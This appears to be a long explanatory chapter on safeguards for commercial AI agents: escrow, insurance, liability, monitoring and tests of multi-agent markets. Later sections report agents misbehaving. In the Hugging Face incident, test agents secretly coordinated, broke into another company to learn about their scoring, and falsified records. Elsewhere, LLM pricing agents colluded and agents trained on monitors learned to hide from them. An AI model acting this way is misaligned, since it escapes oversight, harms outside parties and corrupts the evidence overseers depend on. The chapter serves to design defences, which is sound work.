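In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a procedure for jobs that need insurance as well as escrow. In their example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow. An underwriter, who takes on the risk of failure, quotes a 20-cent premium and asks the agent's provider to lock up $1. If the user pays the premium and the provider locks up the $1, the agent receives the $10.

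An evaluator then checks the bank's receipt. If the exchange went as agreed, the provider receives its fee and gets its $1 back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to the policy's limit, while the provider may lose its $1. If the user won't pay the premium or the provider won't lock up the money, a person can still approve the job but bears the whole risk.

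When an assistant agent acts for the user, it and the underwriter can release the money without a human signature. The underwriter has a reason to be careful because it pays for failures, but only up to the coverage limit. A firm that could lose more than this limit should still require a person's approval.

In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the premium is

estimated chance of failure × (amount − collateral) × (1 + loading).

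The collateral is the money the provider locks up, and the loading is an extra charge for costs and profit. For a $10,000 order with a 1 per cent chance of failure and $2,000 of collateral, the premium without loading is $80. Small errors in judging risk can make the premium far too high. If the underwriter spots every job that will fail but also wrongly expects 5 per cent of the good ones to fail, its estimate of the failure rate rises to almost 6 per cent and the premium rises to $476. The customer would have no reason to buy, because its expected loss is only $100.

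The 5,000 simulated jobs had an average failure rate of 15 per cent. With no loading and perfect estimates of risk, users bought cover for 44.6 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 per cent compared with a market without insurance. With a loading of 100 per cent, they bought cover for only 12.6 per cent, and losses fell by 24 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of insurance, because users' losses exclude the premiums they paid.

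The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading and $9,431 ahead with a loading of 60 per cent. Hua and colleagues take the debt as proof that a premium without loading is too low, but it may have been bad luck. Under their formula, such a premium equals the average payout, and $1,412 is small compared with the roughly $560,000 at stake in all the jobs. A real underwriter would still need a loading to pay its staff and build up reserves.

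An insurer's popularity was a poor sign of its financial health. When the underwriter failed to recognise any risky jobs, it charged nothing, users insured 82 per cent of jobs, and it lost $67,483. A marketplace choosing an insurer should check the insurer's reserves and past claims as well as its price.

The simulation also made insurance easier than it would be in practice. The underwriter recognised every covered failure and paid without a dispute, and nobody filed a false claim. Jobs failed independently, so the underwriter never faced a shared fault like the one that cost the insurer of 200 firms $7.2 million.

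## Judging whether insurance reduces harm

Insurance pays the purchasing firm for some of its bad orders, but it can also change how many the firm makes. A firm whose insurer pays $6,000 of every $8,000 loss has less reason to phone a supplier before paying, a problem called moral hazard. However, the insurer may refuse to cover the firm until it installs an action firewall. If being insured led the firm to make two more bad orders a year through carelessness, and the insurer's demands prevented only one, insurance would have increased the harm, even if the insurer paid every claim.

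### The case for insurers as regulators

Insurers have some of the powers of a safety regulator. They can inspect customers' systems, require safeguards, charge careless customers more and reject the worst applicants. Because they receive claims from many customers, they can find causes of losses that no single customer would notice. They can also pay for safety research. An insurer that approves a dangerous system loses money when the system fails, whereas an ordinary auditor risks mainly its reputation.

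Trout and colleagues want insurers to do all of this for AI agents, and they point to earlier technologies that insurers helped make safer. In 1894, insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. The laboratory's mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

US motor insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, and the institute then makes the tests harder. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the fall to design changes that the ratings prompted.

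Malpractice insurers and US anaesthetists pooled confidential claims files to learn what had gone wrong in operations. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15 to 25 per cent off their premiums. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators of US nuclear plants created an institute to inspect their plants and a mutual insurer, which they own. An operator must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the mutual, and its inspection results affect its premium. Serious incidents have since declined sharply.

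These examples compare conditions before and after insurers got involved, but other things changed too. Carmakers also faced government standards, and federal regulators could revoke a nuclear plant's licence. The tenfold fall in anaesthesia deaths doesn't show how many lives the claims project saved. The crash tests are better evidence, because particular design changes can be traced to them.

### When insurers failed to reduce harm

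*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an earlier paper by the report's lead author, covers cases where insurance failed to reduce harm as well as cases where it succeeded. It cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Cohen and Dehejia, which found strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance, leading to more deaths. But a more recent US study, by Jin and Vasserman, found that drivers became 30 per cent safer when they let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Whether car insurance reduces harm may therefore depend on whether the insurer monitors driving or only pays claims.

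Insurers don't always monitor the parties they cover. Baker and Griffith found in 2006 that insurers covering company directors against lawsuits often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct. In a 2015 study of insurance against discrimination claims, Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to promote a healthy workplace.

A liability insurer saves money if fewer people are hurt, but also if fewer injured people win their cases. It will prefer to fight claims whenever lawyers cost less than safety engineers. According to research that Trout cites, for example, some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings secret after a breach, so other companies can't learn from it.

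Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring agents, since both involve software that changes quickly and faults that many customers share. Its record is mixed. Insurers competed by keeping their claims data to themselves, and the major ones didn't form a company to pool it until 2021. They eventually agreed on some minimum safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have blunted the surge in ransomware of 2020 and 2021 if they had agreed on such safeguards sooner. That is plausible but speculative, and it doesn't show how many breaches the requirements prevented.

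Healthy profits also don't show that an insurer has made anyone safer. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. This was because they had priced the risk well and excluded or limited many of the worst losses, neither of which prevents an attack.

### What has to be true for insurance to help

Trout proposes a two-step test. The first step is to ask whether companies take too little care without insurance, because if they already take the right amount, insurance can only make them more careless. The second is to ask whether the insurer will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. The table applies the test's main conditions to ordinary mistakes by agents and to disasters costing more than about $100 million. The first four conditions belong to the first step.

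| Condition | Everyday agent errors | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere | Often false, since many victims are customers | Often true, since many victims are outsiders |
| The company can't pay for the harm | Usually false | True of smaller developers |
| The company underestimates the risk | Frequent errors soon correct it | Likely, since it has never had such an accident |
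| Rivals share the benefit of its safety work | Partly true | True, since one disaster could discredit the whole industry |
| The policy is large enough to justify close inspection | Rarely true | True, if the insurer covers the risk at all |
| The insurer has to study causes in advance | It can wait for claims and adjust its prices | True, since one claim could ruin it |
| The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Rivals can poach its safer customers | True if one insurer covers the industry |
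| Liability is clear enough to make safety pay better than legal manoeuvres | Fairly true between parties to a contract | Uncertain |

Everyday errors mostly fail the first step, because the purchasing firm already loses $8,000 on each bad order and doesn't need an insurer to give it a reason to prevent them. An insurer could still help by showing the firm which agents are reliable, as the crash-test ratings do for cars. Catastrophic harm passes the first step easily, but insurers now exclude most of it, so they have little reason to prevent it.

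Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance for small, frequent pollution either increased it or reduced it only slightly. Insurance for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

The condition about keeping the benefit explains why insurers often do so little research. Suppose a $10 million research project would save insurers a total of $50 million in claims. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $5 million, so it wouldn't pay for the project alone. If all the insurers shared the cost in proportion to their size, that insurer would pay $1 million and gain $4 million overall. The motor insurers solved this problem by funding an institute together.

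A single insurer would stand to gain the full $50 million, but it could also have a reason to hold safety back. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it fell short of a reasonable standard, which in practice often means what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

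### Why a company that can't pay buys too little cover

A hypothetical developer has $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. Full insurance would cost at least $20 million a year and would mostly protect other people, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

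It also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve the chance of disaster.

| Arrangement | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.5 million | No |
| Compulsory full cover, premium reflects the safeguard | $10 million | Yes |
| Compulsory full cover, same premium either way | Nothing | No |

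The safeguard prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is well worth $3 million to society. Compulsory cover gives the developer a reason to buy the safeguard only if the insurer can recognise it and lowers the premium. With a flat premium, the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now protects its $1 billion too. A flat premium may still persuade the developer to give up or scale back the dangerous activity, since it has to pay $20 million a year to continue. Trout thinks this alone would be useful, because competition probably pushes developers to release systems too widely and too soon.

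Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. So if the largest developers neglect the risk of disasters, it is more likely because they are racing for customers, are overconfident or know that rivals would also benefit from their safety research than because they couldn't pay for the damage.

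### Compulsory cover, mutual pools and state backstops

Trout thinks a law that simply required every AI company to carry $100 million of liability insurance would achieve little. Insurers would exclude disasters, and the largest companies would meet the requirement through captives (insurers they own), which can't correct their owners' overconfidence.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it didn't own. Such an insurer would be hard to find, because Trout expects most to refuse cover above $500 million. Insurers told him that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy.

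The developers could then form a mutual, as the nuclear operators did. Its members would have a direct interest in one another's safety and could share the cost of research. Trout proposes that governments threaten to force commercial insurers into a joint pool if the developers fail to agree. The Three Mile Island accident supports his preference for a mutual, since the plant already had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, at the time.

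But a mutual insurer with five members holding equal shares would spread a $20 billion loss over far fewer companies than an ordinary insurer would. Each member would owe $4 billion, and a small one might not be able to pay. A member that neglected safety would bear only a fifth of the resulting loss, so the mutual would have to inspect its members and be willing to expel them. Because the members would be competitors, they would also need legal permission to agree on safety rules, and someone would have to check that they didn't use those rules to keep out newcomers.

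A state backstop covers losses too large for anyone else to cover. For US nuclear plants, private insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs losses beyond that. Without a backstop, insurers may leave the market just when customers need them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and halted building projects whose lenders required it.

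The US government then created a backstop for terrorism insurance, and insurers returned. But the government doesn't charge insurers according to their risk, and researchers have found signs that the insurers became less careful. A fund that charges everyone the same rate has a similar weakness. The US oil-spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. A government could avoid this by charging premiums that vary with safeguards, but it would find AI risk at least as hard to judge as insurers do.

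Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics of this approach, expect insurers to price the risk of individual AI companies only crudely, using factors such as size and sector. Trout concedes that finer pricing will be hard, but replies that insurers can still refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. This works only if someone knows which protections prevent disasters. Trout has an interest in the debate because his employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and could gain customers if cover became compulsory.

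### A start-up that stopped after a month

Flo and Rudolf tried to build an AI insurer partly because they hoped it would make AI safer. They spent a month on the idea when Claude 3.5 was a current model, and interviewed 15 people in the insurance industry and 20 potential customers. They ruled out the leading AI laboratories as customers because the laboratories were large enough to bear most losses themselves and knew far more about the risks than an insurer would.

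They settled on companies that made AI tools for lawyers. These tools had no claims history, so they planned to have assessors compare each tool's error rate with that of human lawyers. If the rates were the same, the insurer would base the premium on lawyers' malpractice claims. That might work for estimating the average loss, but it would leave out the risk that every copy of a tool misreads the same clause.

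Several legal AI companies wanted insurance, and one had already designed its own policy with a specialist insurer. Other potential customers had used AI only for low-stakes work and had thought little about its risks. Many feared damage to their reputation most, and said that money wouldn't repair it.

The founders stopped because they couldn't find a reinsurer, a larger company that would back their policies. Finding one normally takes a new insurance company 6 to 24 months, and they had decided to continue only if they could clearly find one in under six. They also had no contacts in the industry. They still thought the idea was promising for a more patient team, and other companies now sell such policies.

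The founders' experience is a reason for caution about relying on insurers to prevent the first disaster. Reinsurers wanted past claims as evidence, and the founders concluded that the insurance industry might take AI seriously only after a large loss.

### Checking an insurer's claim to improve safety

Suppose an insurer tells the purchasing firm that its customers have fewer bad orders because of its requirements. The firm can ask for four things:

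1. **Loss data.** The insurer should report bad orders per 1,000, including losses below the deductible and claims it refused. Otherwise, it could make its record look better by raising deductibles or adding exclusions.
2. **Premium differences.** With a good filter and reviewer, the firm has 2.8 bad orders a year and pays $28,000 for cover. Without them it would have 10, and the same pricing would give a premium of $100,000. If the insurer takes only $1,000 off for having both, its prices give firms almost no reason to install them.
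3. **Inspections.** The insurer should say how often it tests agents, what it tests and how many customers had to fix something or lost their cover. If nobody has ever failed, the inspection may be only a form.
4. **Behaviour before and after cover.** The insurer should show whether customers raised their agents' spending limits or reviewed fewer held orders once they had a policy.

The last comparison also needs similar firms without the insurance. AIUC roughly estimates that AI incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so an insurer that did nothing could still have reported a large improvement among its customers. Careful firms may also be more willing to accept inspections, as safer drivers were more willing to let their insurer monitor them. The fairest test would introduce a new requirement for randomly chosen customers a year before the rest.

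Such a test needs many firms. If a requirement prevented a fifth of bad orders, one firm's yearly average would fall from 2.8 to about 2.2, a change too small to distinguish from luck. Across 200 firms, the total would fall from 560 to 448, a drop that luck alone would rarely produce if the bad orders had separate causes. For rare disasters, even 200 firms would be far too few, so a buyer would have to judge the insurer by its inspections and the safeguards it demands.

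## Combining the mechanisms and testing them on groups of agents

The purchasing firm can't afford every safeguard on every order. If its agent buys a $40 keyboard, a $10 human check is worth its cost only if the order has more than a one-in-four chance of being bad, and a $2,500 arbitration is never worth it. Four questions can help the firm choose which safeguards to use.

| Question | If yes | If no |
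|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | Let the agent act, and keep a tested way to reverse the action | Filter the action or have a person check it first |
| Can someone measure the harm? | Use a deposit or insurance that pays the loss | Agree a fixed penalty and limit what the agent can do |
| Can the injured party prove it? | Pay automatically from a deposit | Use escrow, an on-site check or an arbitrator |
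| Will the parties deal again? | Rely more on reputation and repeat business | Hold the payment until delivery, or ask for a deposit |

The answers vary a lot between dealings.

| Dealing | Undo? | Measure? | Prove? | Deal again? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 keyboard from an unknown seller | Yes, if the money is in escrow | Yes | Usually | Probably not | Spending limit, escrow |
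| A change to a customer database | Only with a working backup | Mostly | Yes, if the host signs the record | Yes | Narrow access, backup, deposit |
| A leak of private data | No | Hardly | Sometimes | The victims may never have dealt with the agent | Keeping data from the agent, human approval, insurance |
| A three-year supply contract | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes, until it ends | Repeat business, then escrow |

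At the firm's usual rate of one bad order in 100, the expected loss on the keyboard is 40 cents. If escrow costs more than that, the firm should accept the occasional loss.

Whether a database change is reversible depends on the firm's setup. PocketOS had backups, but the same token could delete both the backups and the live data. A firm should keep a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach, and have someone restore it once before relying on it.

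Telling an agent to be discreet does little to protect private data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites tests in which models leaked information in about 40 per cent of summaries of multi-party meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions. It suggests giving the agent placeholders instead of names and addresses, and having a separate program fill in the real details only for recipients with permission to see them.

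The prospect of repeat business deters a supplier from cheating for most of a long contract, but not near the end. Suppose a supplier earns $1,000 by filling an order and $8,000 by keeping the payment without delivering, and the firm would stop buying from it if it cheated. With nine orders left, cheating would lose the supplier $9,000 of profit, so it does better to deliver, but with seven left it would lose only $7,000, so cheating is more profitable. If the firm puts the last eight payments in escrow, cheating is never profitable.

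A safeguard is also worth less once others are in place. Suppose half of the firm's bad orders never arrive, and escrow would prevent all of those losses. On its own, escrow would save $40,000 a year, or $40 an order. With a good filter and reviewer, the remaining bad orders cost $22,400 a year, and adding escrow would save half of that, or about $11 an order.

### Who installs what

The firm can't install all of these safeguards itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote with funding from the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may have accepted common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. In the first setting, the organisation can install all the safeguards. In the second, three parties share the work.

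| Who acts | What they can install | Example for the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation deploying the agent | Permissions, filters, human review, logs | A $10,000 limit on each order |
| The parties to the agreement | Shared definitions, joint tests, incident reports, a named arbitrator | One meaning of "delivered" for both agents |
| The operator of the shared infrastructure | Identity checks, reputation records, cooling-off periods, automatic halts | A day in which either side can cancel |

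Some failures need action from more than one party. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer lets its agent spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent has been negotiating for days and checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check the limit again before committing, and the marketplace could have limited the damage with a cooling-off period.

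The framework advises firms to treat every counterparty on the open internet as possibly hostile. A firm can restrict its agent to a narrow job, or let it deal with counterparties that have adopted the same voluntary standards. A firm may also enter this setting without noticing, when customers start sending their own agents to a service designed for humans.

No operator can yet reliably tell everyone that an agent's credential is no longer valid, or halt a failure spreading across several marketplaces. It is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted other people's trading to stop such a failure.

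### What goes wrong only in groups

Agents can act together without agreeing to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Margins rose by about 36 per cent where there were two or three competitors, although the programs had no direct way to communicate. A filter on any one station would have allowed each price change, since raising a price breaks no rule. Only someone who can compare all the sellers' prices is likely to spot the pattern.

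Reviewers and raters may share the faults of the agents they judge. The framework cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a supplier's agent and the buyer's reviewing agent misread a contract in the same way, both will report success, and the supplier's reputation will improve.

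Using different models isn't enough if they all rely on the same bad evidence. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the group, such as the carrier's delivery record.

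Acts that are each too small to matter can also add up to harm. If 1,000 buying agents each cost a supplier $5 in needless requests, the supplier loses $5,000, but no single claim is worth filing and no agent has broken a promise. In GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as fisheries, language models usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. An agent that holds back alone gains little, because the others take what it leaves. The framework therefore recommends that whoever runs the shared system set quotas or prices for everyone.

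One safeguard can weaken another. A deposit gives a provider a reason to hide records that would prove a claim against it. Insurance may make people less careful. If the firm's reviewer relaxed and rejected 60 per cent of the held bad orders instead of 90 per cent, 5.2 bad orders a year would go through instead of 2.8. Monitoring can also backfire if developers train agents to score well on a monitor, because the agents may learn to hide what it is meant to detect. The framework therefore advises keeping such scores out of training.

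### The Hugging Face incident

Several of these problems occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.)

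Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the expected answers but believed that the scoring program would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

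The agents influenced one another. One hesitated because the attack was outside its task, but went ahead after another gave it permission. A few refused to take part. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages before the attack joined it.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI's repair of the service also erased the messages. The leaders handling the failure didn't know what the agents had been using the service for. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

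Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led it to discover the next day that its agents were responsible. California's complaint alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

| Mechanism | How it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Action firewall | OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the records, and it flagged many dangerous actions |
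| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | OpenAI had such monitors but didn't use them on these tests |
| Human check | Someone with authority to stop the tests could have acted on the warnings in May |
| Records outside the agents' control | METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined |
| Reputation, contracts and deposits | Very little, because the agents had no dealings with Hugging Face and no good name to lose |
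| Liability and insurance | They could have compensated Hugging Face afterwards |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it has improved that system using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

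The falsified records were small-scale tests, as far as METR could tell, but they show why evidence should not be kept only in an agent's own environment. METR had so many long records to read that it left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The search for falsified records missed some cases, mostly because the falsification was complex, METR thinks. A second search with another company's model would help to show whether using a model involved in the incident also contributed.

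The investigation wasn't fully independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed the questions with METR in advance and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It reported that, except where noted, the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the cause back to training, which could take weeks or months and was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to.

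### Fining pricing agents that collude

Pierucci and colleagues propose changing what agents stand to gain or lose, because outside rules can't rely on agents being well-intentioned. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on agents that could profit by colluding.

Two agents each ran a firm selling the same two products. In every round, each agent decided how much of each product to sell, and a larger total supply lowered the price. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one product.

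The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions forbade it, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together. It then applied a published scale of penalties:

1. A public warning.
2. A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
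3. Suspension from the market for several rounds.

Firms could earn credits towards smaller fines by competing again, and each round they received a notice of their status.

A fine's deterrent effect, like a deposit's, depends on its size and the chance of detection. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by competing and $1,200 by colluding. The lowest fine, $420, would deter collusion only if the chance of detection were at least 48 per cent. The highest fine, $1,200, would deter it at a chance of only 17 per cent.

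The six pairings set GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and each other. Each arrangement had 90 runs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Ban with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

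The written ban made little difference. GPT-5 Mini even colluded more under the ban when playing against a copy of itself, though that result comes from only 15 runs per arrangement. With penalties, the average score fell in all six pairings. If penalties had no effect, all six would change in the same direction only about one time in 32.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Publishing the penalties therefore wasn't enough to prevent collusion from the start, and the agents seem to have needed the warnings and fines as well.

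The main weakness is that the program and the researchers measured collusion in much the same way, by how far each firm specialised and dominated a product. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. Total profit fell by 16 per cent, but fines account for part of that, so the drop doesn't show how much customers gained. The experiment had no group that received notices without fines, so it can't show whether the fines themselves mattered. It also didn't include firms known to be competing honestly, so nobody can tell how many fines were mistakes.

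Publishing all the rules is fairer to agents but can make cheating easier. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules so that agents know what to expect and outsiders can check the penalties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping the trigger points for automatic halts secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. A marketplace could publish what it forbids and the penalties, but keep the exact trigger points secret and let an independent auditor examine them.

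### Who could run these institutions

| Operator | Best case | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A platform | It already has the orders, payments and identities, so it can act at once | It earns money from the deals it is supposed to police |
| Competing private firms | Customers can leave a careless verifier or insurer | They may go easy on the companies that pay them |
| A public ledger | No single company can refuse a payment or quietly change the records | The people who write or vote on its rules may also trade on it |
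| The state | It can make everyone take part and investigate without permission | It may protect companies that it buys from or wants to promote |

A platform is best placed to detect collusion because it can compare every seller's prices, but it may not want to. If it takes 5 per cent of $10 million in sales, and collusion raises prices by 10 per cent without reducing the number of orders, its income rises by $50,000.

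Competition between private firms doesn't necessarily solve this. If suppliers choose their own verifier, they may prefer the most lenient one, and buyers may take years to notice. It would be better for buyers and suppliers to choose the verifier together and pay equal shares of a flat fee. METR's investigation shows that taking no payment isn't enough to make an investigator independent if it needs the company's permission to see the evidence.

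A public ledger works best for simple rules about facts already on the ledger, such as a missed payment. Rules about deliveries depend on an outside source, which may have its own conflicts of interest.

The state is slower and its powers stop at its borders, but it can require companies to keep records and hand them over. It could also pay for services that no company wants to provide for everyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites and became nearly universal. Agents have no equivalent service for identity, and a company has little reason to provide one for agents it doesn't control. The framework suggests that a standards body could provide it with government funding.

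Dividing the work would limit each operator's conflict of interest. For the purchasing firm, the marketplace could hold the payments and check identities, and an arbitrator with no share in the sales could settle disputes. The state could investigate serious incidents, since a company that has caused one shouldn't set the terms of the investigation.

### A test plan

A marketplace can test a set of mechanisms on separate groups of agents before relying on it. It should randomly assign whole groups to different arrangements, because agents in the same group affect one another. If half the sellers in one market faced fines for colluding, the other half would change their prices too.

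The test should include at least four arrangements: no rules (the control), written rules, rules with notices but no penalties, and the full set of mechanisms. It should compare the groups on five measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Harm left uncompensated | Harm done, minus harm repaired and money paid to victims | Leaving out the total harm |
| False alarms | Share of good actions that the mechanisms block, delay or penalise | Counting only the ones that somebody disputes |
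| Change in misconduct | Attempts per 1,000 actions, compared with the control | Using the same signs that trigger the penalties |
| Time to settle | Time from the harm to a payment or final refusal | Leaving out unresolved cases |
| Cost | Fees, staff time, interest on deposits and good deals lost | Ignoring costs to suppliers and customers |

Total harm matters because compensation can hide an increase in it. Suppose the control groups have 100 bad orders that cost $8,000 each, and nobody compensates the victims. The groups with the full set of mechanisms have 120 such orders, but victims receive $900,000 of their $960,000 loss. Uncompensated harm has fallen from $800,000 to $60,000, yet the agents have done $160,000 more damage.

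The marketplace should also include agents whose behavior the experimenters know in advance, such as sellers programmed to deliver honestly, sellers that steal at a known rate, and pairs that collude while avoiding the obvious signs. The experimenters can then count penalties on honest sellers as false alarms and undetected thefts as misses. A separate team that knows all the rules should try to defeat the mechanisms. Some groups of agents should use a single model and others a mixture. The experimenters should also give several sellers a faulty update at once to test whether the deposits and insurance can cover the losses.

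The number of groups matters more than the number of orders in each. If six groups use the full set of mechanisms and six serve as controls, the chance that all six would outperform every control by luck alone is 1 in 924. If the results overlap, the marketplace will need more groups. Before the test, it should decide which measures matter most and how large an improvement would justify the cost.

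If the simulated test goes well, the marketplace can repeat it with real orders, starting with small ones and a few agents. It should keep some control groups as it raises the limits, and test again when providers change their models or many new agents join. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of others, then six months later competes with dozens for the same reservations.
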